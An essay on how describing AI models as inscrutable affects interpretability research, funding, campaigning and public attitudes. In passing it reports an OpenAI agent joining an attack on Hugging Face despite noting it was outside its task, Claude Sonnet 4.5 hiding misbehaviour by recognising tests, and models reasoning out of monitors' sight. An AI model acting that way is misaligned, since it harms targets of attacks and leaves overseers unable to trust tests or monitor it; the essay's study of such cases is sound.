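Auditors may also be losing their easiest source of explanations, the reasoning that models write down before they act. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators found a note in which one of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside its task, but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators could get this explanation without examining activations. But there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called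 "often-unreliable".

A model's account of itself can also be wrong. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose commentary appears alongside Nanda's, cite earlier Anthropic research on how a language model adds numbers. The model described a method that had little to do with the one it had used.

Nanda explains that a model can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing the next word, so it does better on hard tasks if it writes down its intermediate results, where people can read them. This has made written reasoning very informative, but a larger model can fit in more steps before each word, and the most worrying steps might be among those it never writes down. Nanda doesn't think monitoring written reasoning will work forever, and Lindsey's December report on Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that it is already becoming less useful.

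The Jacobian lens could replace some of what auditors lose, because it detects steps a model doesn't write down. Google DeepMind has similar hopes for the open tools it released in December 2025, which it describes as a microscope for finding gaps between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. But Nanda warns that tools that translate activations into words may stop working if companies train models to reason at length without words.

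Yudkowsky and Soares compare a model to a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how a differential works wants to hear about the gears, and an account of its atoms would be accurate but useless. In 2023 researchers could describe a language model's atoms, and they can now also describe a few of the gears behind some answers. Instead of "nobody knows how it works", it would be more accurate to say that researchers can identify some of the concepts a model uses, trace some of its steps and change much of its behaviour, but can't yet explain most of what it does or reliably predict how it will behave in situations unlike their tests.

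## Whether the rhetoric changes what safety researchers work on

Safety researchers who agree about how little anyone can explain still choose different work. Some trace circuits, some test behaviour, and some have left research to campaign for a halt. Inscrutability rhetoric could have pushed them in any of these directions, and each possibility would leave different traces:

- The rhetoric may discourage people from studying model internals by making the work sound futile. Researchers should then avoid mechanistic interpretability or leave it, even when it is going well, and give impossibility as their reason.
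- It may attract people and money by making the work sound urgent. Newcomers and funders should then mention how little anyone understands, and interpretability should grow faster than other safety research.
- It may move effort to behavioural evaluation and governance, because people can test or regulate a machine that they can't read. Groups doing that work should then grow fastest, and people who leave interpretability should join them.

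Describing models as inscrutable could deter some people from safety research and attract others, since people interpret the description differently. A student may take "nobody understands these models" to mean that nobody ever will, which is a reason to avoid studying them, or that nobody does yet, which is a reason to start.

Writers have also used opposite descriptions of AI models to promote interpretability research. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* begins with "grown, not built", then argues that reverse-engineering ought to be possible because anyone with the computer can see all the neurons. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) encourages the same work by calling neural networks "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". If both descriptions can be used to call for more research, the choice between "grown" and "built"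 may matter less than the argument that follows.

### What the headcounts show

The blog post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, up from 300 in 2022. It estimates that the number working full-time on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to about 500 over the same period. This faster growth in non-technical work is what we would expect if the rhetoric moved people towards governance.

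The post lists each organisation with its type of work, its staff and the year it started. Adding up the entries for four types of work gives a more detailed picture:

| Type of work | Groups | Staff | Staff in groups that started in 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 65 |
| Evaluation | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Governance | 16 | 223 | 111 |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | 46 |

Evaluation stands out because everyone in that row works for a group only a few years old. But about half the people in interpretability also work for new groups, so the field has hardly lacked recruits. Wiblin says interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

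ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could explain much of this growth, even if describing models as inscrutable had no effect. It gave researchers a more interesting object to study and governments a reason to hire. Three government bodies set up in 2023 or 2024, in Brussels, London and Washington, account for 85 of the non-technical staff. A government that has passed an AI law needs people to enforce it, regardless of how its legislators describe AI.

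The figures are also rough. The author found organisations with help from an AI research tool and estimated their staff from their websites. One commenter objected that the list misses academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Another, who works at a Cambridge institute that the list credits with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, although the company has many other safety teams, and puts Google DeepMind's interpretability team in a miscellaneous category. It also includes one training organisation twice.

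Publication counts don't settle the matter either. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* page lists 34 papers from 2025 on testing what models can do, 13 on how well they work alone and 11 on whether they understand their own situation. These counts show that evaluation was an active research area, but not that it drew anyone away from interpretability.

The largest group of safety researchers adjusts models until their outputs improve, which requires no explanation of the models' internals. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people do this work. Companies cannot sell a chatbot without it, so commercial demand explains the group's size better than descriptions of models as black boxes do. Arb Research also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies it compares. If the rhetoric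 attracts people to safety work, it has attracted few of these companies' employees.

### Anthropic studied networks before it had the slogan

Anthropic seems to be the best example of rhetoric attracting resources. Its founders say often and prominently that nobody understands AI models, and Amodei has appealed for more interpretability researchers. The company pays for one of the largest interpretability teams, and in August 2025 it helped organise a meeting of researchers from universities and companies to discuss the field's next five years.

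But the influence may run mostly from the research to the rhetoric. Olah was studying the insides of image-recognition networks before Anthropic existed, and the comparison of AI models to growing things came largely from him. Someone who spends years trying to understand networks will naturally describe them as hard to understand. Anthropic's leaders had other reasons to fund his work, including their belief that powerful AI would arrive soon and the prospect of selling explanations to industries that need them.

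The events of 2026 are a better test, because the team's work changed while the company's language stayed much the same. In his Vatican speech in May, Olah was still stressing that AI models are not like airplanes. By December the team had moved much of its effort to research that would help safety sooner, and Lindsey attributed this to changes in how models behaved. The company's language is therefore a poor explanation for the shift.

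### Why MIRI turned to campaigning

The rhetoric may not have a single effect on research priorities. Yudkowsky and Soares say as forcefully as anyone that nobody understands AI, and they still want more money for interpretability, but their own institute, MIRI, moved towards politics.

Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, explained the decision in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but had gained some hope that governments would act, because politicians and the public had responded to warnings better than he expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on Time magazine's website for a week, and the leader of the US Senate opened a forum by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely they thought doom was. Bourgon still considered policy very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely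 to than any other plan he knew of. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as MIRI's new top priority, although MIRI continued to support some technical research.

Ignorance does play a part in this reasoning. Bourgon wanted an international halt to last until people's understanding had "drastically changed", and he thought that current knowledge of how to align advanced systems fell far short of what was needed. But in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT and nearly five before his book brought "grown, not crafted" to a wide audience, Soares had already written that a MIRI research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That programme was also not aimed at tracing circuits in language models. MIRI's change of activity is therefore weak evidence that the rhetoric drives people out of mechanistic interpretability.

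MIRI might still have influenced other people's choices. One commenter on the announcement predicted that it would fail in politics but "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". A second commenter agreed with MIRI that research was no longer the best use of effort, because extinction might be 5 to 20 years away. The second commenter was discouraged by the lack of time, not by a belief that models can't be understood, and thought research could continue once the necessary laws were in place.

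Someone at MIRI added a dissent to the announcement. The writer accepted that a short campaign for regulation could help, but thought MIRI had most to offer over the longer term through research. The writer also thought that technical evidence would persuade regulators and AI companies more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public would, and that officials needed to know which measurements to put in safety standards. On this view, a campaign based on how little people understand AI creates work for researchers.

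*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* records MIRI's move from technical research to advocacy as two entries, a technical organisation of 10 people that closed in 2024 and an advocacy group of 5 that started the same year. Anyone who read only the totals would not know that these were the same organisation.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of direction in much more detail. In March 2025 it reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, the tools that break a model's activations into features. The team had spent much of 2024 improving them without a list of the model's true concepts to check the features against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore decided to test whether the tools were useful. They reasoned that if the tools were eventually going to help with hard problems such as detecting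 deception, the tools should already make some easier task possible.

The task was to recognise prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful. For comparison, the researchers used a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. It learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples, then adds up the weighted activations. A high total means the prompt is probably harmful. The probes based on sparse autoencoders used features instead of activations, sometimes only one feature. The researchers expected these probes to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

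They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2, an open Google model. To make the task harder, they used jailbreaks to hide the harm in some requests and included innocent prompts that looked dangerous, such as one that asked how many words a harmful request contained. The final test had 3,850 prompts from different sources, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating a harmful request in capital letters.

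The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, so it ranked roughly one pair in a thousand in the wrong order. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, and did well on similar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

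Some of the necessary information was also lost, because sparse autoencoders never rebuild a model's activations exactly. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts, which would mean getting 40 to 50 pairs in a thousand wrong instead of one.

Sparse autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks separated harmless from harmful prompts very well because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025) found such flaws with simpler methods too. It tested sparse autoencoders on many datasets and found that they sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to the simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

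The DeepMind researchers weren't sure what had gone wrong. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the sparse autoencoders might have failed to learn the right ones. They said this result alone wouldn't have changed their research plans, but other teams had reported similar failures when using sparse autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge. They gave the method a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, supports that judgement. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

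These results count against one tool, but the linear probe's score is encouraging for people who want to monitor models. The activations contained information about harmful intent, and the probe could extract it with little compute. "Black box" is a poor description of such a model, even if nobody can explain how the model arrived at that information.

### From reverse-engineering to practical problems

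Later in 2025 the DeepMind team made a broader change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the team wrote that they had stopped aiming for a complete account of how neural networks work. Instead, they would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks that today's models make possible.

Their favourite example came from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate fell to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team recorded the model's activations for two prompts, one saying that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a steering vector. When they then subtracted this vector from the model's activations, Sonnet misbehaved about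 8% of the time.

Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than a vector made from a single pair of prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

The team gave other reasons for the change. Models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as scheming and recognising tests, so researchers no longer had to guess what future problems would look like. Most existing techniques worked poorly on models that reason at length and use tools. The team also took seriously the possibility that human-level AI was only 2 to 5 years away, which favours research likely to produce results soon. It kept ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", admitted that more time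 and investment might make it work, and did not say that understanding was impossible.

The team still studies models' internals, since probes and steering vectors both use a model's activations. Some of its new work concentrates on behaviour, for example by looking for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. But the team presented this as using the simplest method that answers the question, and recommended more complicated methods when simple ones fail.

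One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The objection would be serious if every team followed DeepMind's example, but it is less so while other teams still pursue deep theories. The DeepMind researchers also leave room for work driven by curiosity, although they try to check after two weeks whether it is leading anywhere.

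Individual researchers made similar moves for their own reasons. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) wrote that he wanted to know about a model's goals and beliefs, and that he cared how it does a particular kind of arithmetic only if the answer helped with that. By 2025 he was lead author on a paper about preventing bad behaviour by asking for it during training. His move fits the idea that effort is shifting towards behaviour, but he was following his interests, which the opacity of models had made hard to pursue through mechanistic interpretability.

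Nanda's doubts predate his team's announcements. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda* profile, he has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since the middle of 2024. He has taught about 50 participants at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, so his change of mind could redirect more careers than a slogan could.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott against the mechanistic programme

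Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the clearest attempt to discourage this research. In May 2025 they argued in AI Frontiers that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, in which huge numbers of parts each have a small effect. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't say why they chose one parking space over another.

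Their best argument is that a short explanation has to leave things out. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a paragraph. The paragraph may describe the model's usual behaviour well, but danger often lies in unusual cases. If it were right about 99.9% of a million daily requests, it would still be wrong about a thousand. This is a strong reason to doubt that interpretability can certify a model as safe, but a weaker reason to doubt that researchers can explain a particular incident, because an explanation of one case doesn't have to cover the rest.

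Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe a series of disappointments. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly decided a network's answer, but researchers found in 2020 that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the network with random numbers, so those maps couldn't have been showing what the network had learned. A neuron in a language model called BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tested it on a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components of a model called Chinchilla that were involved in a single task, but these components explained the model's answers less well when the task's format changed slightly.

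They conclude that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent", that the field should get fewer resources, and that safety plans should assume it will fail. The first claim was already too strong in 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues had traced how Claude works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the Jacobian lens has since made it harder to defend. The advice about planning is more reasonable, since a plan that needs a breakthrough is risky.

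Yet they still recommend working on models' internals, using representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns spread across many neurons without explaining what each neuron does. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the advice has held up well. Both the steering vector that exposed Sonnet 4.5 and activation capping are methods of this kind. Here the belief that models are too complex to understand part by part led to a different way of working on their internals.

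The essay also shows how a setback can be exaggerated when it is retold. The AI Frontiers newsletter said that DeepMind had deprioritized mechanistic interpretability, while the website version correctly says that the decision concerned sparse autoencoders. A student who read only the newsletter could have decided against working on mechanistic interpretability because of this error.

### Two defences of interpretability

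Three months later, Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, answered sceptics who say that complex systems defy explanation. He replied that biologists study much harder systems and aren't put off. Hendrycks and Hiscott could agree, since their complaint is that interpretability researchers start at the wrong level, as if biologists had started with subatomic particles. But biologists learned a great deal about disease from both molecules and whole organisms, and nobody had to choose the right level for the whole field in advance.

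Potts also disputes the claim that interpretability has produced nothing useful. In 2013 researchers examined what an image network had learned and used their findings to design a better one. Later studies of how language models track word order helped developers build models that can handle very long texts. These results were useful, but they made models more capable and not safer, which is what Soares fears.

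Potts concedes that he had no success story to offer on safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for when such tests stopped working.

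That day may have come sooner than he expected, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 the next month. The steering vector that partly repaired Sonnet 4.5's misalignment test is something like the success story Potts lacked, although it required very little understanding of the model.

Potts's preference for testing also matters to the third hypothesis. He loves interpretability and thinks models can be understood, but he would put evaluation first in the short run because testing currently gives better answers. Someone who counted him among the people moving towards evaluation would be wrong to blame talk of black boxes.

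Nanda's defence is more limited. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective. He also said that safety needs several methods that each add some confidence. If researchers can be fairly sure that one generation of AI isn't sabotaging them, they may be able to trust its help with the next. He was unsure how far this would work, but didn't think it was "completely doomed".

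He also sees a role for interpretability after something goes wrong. Suppose a company finds that its model has put a security hole in the software that monitors the model. The model might be hostile or merely confused, and no one will respond properly until the company can show which. Investigators can gather that evidence without understanding the whole model. This work is needed because models are opaque, and it gives researchers who have given up on fully understanding them a reason to stay in the field.

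### How to separate the words from everything else

In all these cases, several possible causes changed at the same time. Someone who expects powerful AI within five years will probably speak more urgently about how little people understand AI models and also prefer research that produces results quickly. The two would occur together even if the language had no effect. Similarly, a company that hopes to sell explanations of AI models has a commercial reason both to fund interpretability research and to say it is badly needed.

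DeepMind published its results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, Amodei appealed for more researchers in April, and Hendrycks and Hiscott called for fewer resources in May. Because the three came so close together, nobody could have told which was responsible if applications to interpretability programmes had risen or fallen that summer.

An experiment could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of research results. Before applicants to a training programme such as MATS choose a subject, the programme could randomly assign them different versions of a short introduction to AI safety. Half would read that models are black boxes that nobody understands. The others would read the same facts in plain terms, including what researchers can and can't explain. Within each half, some would read about the failure of sparse autoencoders to detect harmful prompts, and others about the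 successes of the Jacobian lens. All applicants would then rank interpretability, evaluation and governance, and the programme would check a year later what they were working on.

The wording itself would have an effect if the phrases changed people's choices regardless of which results they had read about. If only the results changed their choices, the phrases would matter much less than both sides suppose. A third wording, saying that nobody will ever understand these models, could test whether people react differently to "not yet" and "never".

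Suppose 30% of applicants would choose interpretability after reading the plain version and 40% after reading the version with the phrases. The programme would need about 350 people for each wording, or 700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is nearly two-thirds of everyone who worked in AI safety in 2025, by the estimate above, so the participants would have to be students and applicants. Most of them would already have heard the phrases many times, so one more paragraph might have little effect even if years of repetition had strongly influenced them.

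Funders would need a separate test. A foundation could send its reviewers the same proposals with and without an opening paragraph describing AI models as black boxes, and compare the scores. Training programmes could start with less effort by using the application forms they already have to compare how often applicants who chose interpretability and those who chose other areas gave as a reason that nobody understands AI.

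## Whether the rhetoric makes the public fatalistic or favourable to a pause

Most people who hear that nobody understands AI will never choose between interpretability and evaluation research, but they might support a political campaign or decide that the future is out of their hands. Fatalism and support for a pause are easy to confuse because both can come from the same fear, but those who campaign for a pause believe that people can still bring one about, and fatalists don't. To understand how the rhetoric affects the public, we need to measure whether it changes people's belief that action can work, as well as how worried they are.

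### How campaigners choose their words

MIRI compared training to growing in the 2023 *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, nearly two years before its leaders' book came out. Bourgon told American senators that people "have no real understanding" of how AI systems work, because developers grow them more than they build them. He quoted the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had compared designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. Bourgon also called advanced systems "akin to black boxes", because anyone who looks inside sees only trillions of numbers. Olah used the image of growing on Lex Fridman's podcast about a year later, but it isn't clear who took it from whom.

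The website for If Anyone Builds It compares one of interpretability's best results to climbing the first foot of a thousand-foot mountain. Someone who read only that sentence might well give up, but the same page recommends spending far more on interpretability research.

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything). In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), one of its policy advisers, draws on her meetings with British legislators. She recommends the phrase "AI is grown, not built" because it is easy to remember. Legislators who back a campaign have to explain why to colleagues and constituents, and won't speak about an argument they can't repeat. She follows the slogan with an explanation of how training differs from writing code, and with a remark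 Amodei made on a podcast: "Maybe we now like understand 3%" of how AI systems work.

She begins with the scientists and chief executives who signed a 2023 statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, then uses the slogan "grown, not built" to explain what worries them. She says she does this because a legislator who hears the warning from a campaigner will ask how AI could cause extinction, and the campaigner lacks the standing to be believed.

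About one in three of the legislators she met publicly supported the campaign, which is a lot for a statement that mentions extinction. But the figure doesn't show what the slogan contributed. She had no comparison group, and the people she briefed had all agreed to a meeting. Her material also included opinion polls, newspaper articles and the safety rules for bridges and medicines.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, has helped spread a similar message in the United States. Torres (2026) used resources from PauseAI and ControlAI to make *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout for legislators. It says that no one fully understands how these systems work or knows how to keep them reliably aligned, and the same paragraph ends by telling Congress that the time to act is now. All these campaigners cite ignorance as a reason to act, so fatalism would be an unwanted side effect of their work.

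### "Grown" and "3%" in the House of Lords

Both lines that García Martínez recommends appeared in Parliament in January 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, Baroness Foster said on 8 January that developers grow modern AI rather than build it piece by piece like a machine. She concluded that nobody understands these systems, "not even the initial AI developers", and called this frightening. Growing a system doesn't mean that nobody understands it, but the slogan makes that conclusion easy to draw.

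In the same debate, Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's remark about 3%, including the word "maybe". Three weeks later, Lord Clement-Jones presented this guess as an admission, telling the House that Amodei "admits that we understand only 3%" of how current systems work (Hansard, 2026). Neither peer said what the figure was a percentage of.

In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea credits the organisation's work with bringing about both debates. The record partly supports this, since Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt, who opened the debates, each thanked ControlAI for its help. But Amodei's podcast is public, so a peer could have found the remark without a briefing.

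The peers who repeated these lines asked for action. Foster wanted common international rules. Goldsmith wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to control it, and pointed out that the most advanced systems depend on chips that only a few machines can make. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, as proof that countries can act together quickly. Fairfax sounded the most fatalistic when he said that a superintelligent system, which doesn't exist yet, wouldn't let people turn it off. He also asked the government to stop anyone from building one in Britain.

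Several speakers in the second debate doubted that an international moratorium could work, for reasons that had little to do with opacity. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would stand in the way. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at two British AI institutes, thought nobody could enforce it. Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would carry on in secret. They were not fatalistic about AI, though, and all three suggested other measures, such as making companies report on their work, giving the government's testing institute legal powers or developing a kill switch.

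Baroness Kidron offered a different account of losing control in the first debate. She said AI would escape because people have designed systems that nobody is accountable for, can see into clearly or can stop in time, not because it suddenly becomes clever. Like Salvaggio, she treated much of the obscurity as something people had chosen and could change.

Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, but drafting one shows that the campaign thinks legislation could work.

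American legislators have voiced worries about AI without mentioning that models are grown. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional discussion in April at which members raised concerns about pornographic images of real people, federal workers who might give chatbots sensitive data, and a military system that might refuse to use lethal force on moral grounds. Only the last involves a model's own judgement, and a legislator could worry about the first two even if every model were fully transparent.

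### A letter about speed

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an appeal called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,171 signatures at one point, and Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, put the later total above 1,300. Amodei, Clark and Olah signed it, as did Lindsey, Nanda and other interpretability researchers, who could have explained how little anyone understands AI models.

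The letter argues mainly from the speed of AI progress. The companies think they could be close to automating AI research, competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow everyone down together. The letter mentions understanding once, when it warns that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". That warning is about losing whatever understanding people have, whereas Bourgon had told the Senate that nobody understood the systems of 2023. Fist and Khan, of the think tank the Institute for Progress, summarise the letter's case as three claims, none about opacity: automation is close, it would be dangerous, and preparing a way to slow it down is a good response.

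The signatories' comments have the same emphasis. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves 70 of them as they stood on 28 July, and most are about speed, competition or the need to coordinate. Leo Gao, who had said in 2024 that people don't understand how neural networks work, didn't mention this in his comment and wrote instead about a "deadly race" that nobody is willing to leave on their own. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google came closest to arguing from opacity. He wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so "when it matters", and that they need the option of slowing down until they can.

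The letter's signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired this restraint. The drafters wrote about "pacing" instead of a pause or a shutdown and didn't spell out the worst dangers, so people who disagreed about how bad things were could still sign. Supporters of a campaign that begins with "nobody understands these machines and they may kill us" have to accept much more.

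Fear and fatalism need separate measures, as one commenter's statement shows. David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and worried about the chances of getting one in time. He signed anyway because he thought a show of broad agreement would be a valuable step.

### Suggestion and measured effect

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI, including the black box, the organism, the brain and the alien, under which he lists the shoggoth. He argues that an analogy influences which problems officials notice and which laws they consider. If they think of AI as a product, for instance, product-safety law will seem the natural choice, although it may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system. By the same reasoning, calling AI a black box might make people want someone to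 open it, and calling it an alien might make them want it contained.

These are suggestions about how people might respond, and Maas's own examples show that a frightening image can fail to persuade. Campaigners helped win bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines by stressing the injuries those weapons cause. The phrase "killer robots" is at least as vivid but has been less successful.

He also cites a controlled experiment from 2011, in which people read about crime in a city. Those who read that crime was a "beast" recommended more policing than those who read that it was a "virus". The "virus" group put more weight on measures like those used in public health, but most of them still preferred law and order. Dutch researchers who followed up the experiment in 2014 found that the metaphor had no effect.

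Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total, in which people saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, a source of present harms or a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, and didn't make them less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence that a few words can raise perceived risk. But the headlines varied the danger, and didn't isolate the claim that nobody understands the technology.

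*From tools to thieves* (2025) analyses more than 12,000 responses from Americans asked for their own metaphors for AI. People who described AI as a "god" or a "brain" tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who chose "thief" tended to trust it less. Gods are usually thought of as inscrutable, so the result fits Campolo and Crawford's view that mystery can make a machine more impressive. But because people chose their own metaphors, those who already trusted AI may have picked flattering ones.

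The nearest evidence on support for a slowdown is a 2023 American survey of 1,099 people. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses it to examine who favours slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. People were more likely to favour these measures if they saw more risk in AI or trusted the government more, and less likely if they trusted AI companies more. People who trust the government presumably have more confidence that its rules would work, but a single survey can't show that this trust, or seeing more risk in AI, caused the support.

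Together, the studies make it plausible that alarming descriptions of AI raise concern and that concern increases support for restrictions. None of them compares people who heard that AI is inscrutable with people who heard the same warning without that claim. They also don't show whether the claim makes people feel helpless, as the charge of fatalism implies.

### Fear and the means to act on it

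Psychologists have studied frightening messages, mostly about health, for decades. In an experiment that Howard Leventhal and colleagues published in 1965, students at Yale read booklets about tetanus. Some also received a map showing the campus health centre and advice on fitting a visit into their week. About 28% of the students given these instructions got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who read a warning without them. Nearly everyone already knew where the health centre was, but the instructions gave worried students a specific task.

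Later theories explain such results by saying that threatened people judge both how bad the danger is and whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they deal with the danger; otherwise they deal with their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. The evidence for this second response is weaker than people often assume. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers in 2015 and found that frightening messages worked better if they told people that they could act, but found no conditions in which such messages reliably backfired.

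These theories are also hard to apply to AI, because nobody can halt its development alone the way a student can get vaccinated. A voter who writes a letter will rarely know whether it helped. Any sense of being able to act has to come from confidence in other people and in governments.

Versions of the rhetoric differ greatly in what they give people to do. ControlAI asks legislators to sign a statement, which takes minutes, and has a bill ready for them to support. MIRI offers the public a clear but distant aim, an international halt. Amodei's 2025 essay offered research, most of which an ordinary reader can't do. Axios's 2025 column offers even less. It tells readers twice to "sit with" the fact that companies don't know why their models work, reports no sign that the government or the public will demand better, and ends with the companies' hope of working it out. If any version makes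 people feel helpless, that column is more likely to do so than the campaigners' leaflets. Axios's September 2026 column at least says that every leading company now has a team trying to understand its models.

People's conclusions may also depend on whether a remedy requires understanding how models work. If nobody understands them, careful regulation based on inspecting them sounds hopeless. A halt doesn't have this problem, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without understanding the models. The claim that models are not yet understood could therefore move people from supporting such regulation to supporting a halt, without making them fatalistic. Even people who believe that models can never be understood can still campaign for a permanent halt or containment.

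Polls on regulation reveal little about this. García Martínez cites a YouGov survey of the British public, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 79% supported a national AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. If nobody can yet understand a model well enough to prove it safe, the second rule would amount to a ban on new releases, but its supporters may not realise this. A fatalist could also support both measures, because the questions were about what should happen rather than what respondents expected.

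Surveys about control come closer to answering this question. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that more than half of American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and that more than half wanted more control. Feeling powerless while wanting more control isn't fatalism, or at least not yet. But Pew asked about people's own lives, and someone who can't avoid a chatbot at the bank may still think that governments could stop the development of superintelligence.

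A better poll would ask whether governments should halt the most advanced AI and, separately, whether they could. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people say "should" and 50% say "could", and that the figures change to 70% and 35% after people read that nobody understands AI. A campaigner who asked only the first question would see support rise and miss that the message had also persuaded many people that governments could not halt AI. If half of the readers also learned about a specific remedy, such as limits on chips, the poll would show whether that restored their confidence.

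García Martínez did meet defeatism among legislators, but the example she gives is about what governments can do, not about neural networks. Some legislators pointed out that governments haven't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet, and asked how anyone could manage something as powerful as AI. She advises campaigners to agree, and to say that this is why governments should act before the technology is released. Legislators who raise this objection would be no more hopeful if AI companies understood their models better.
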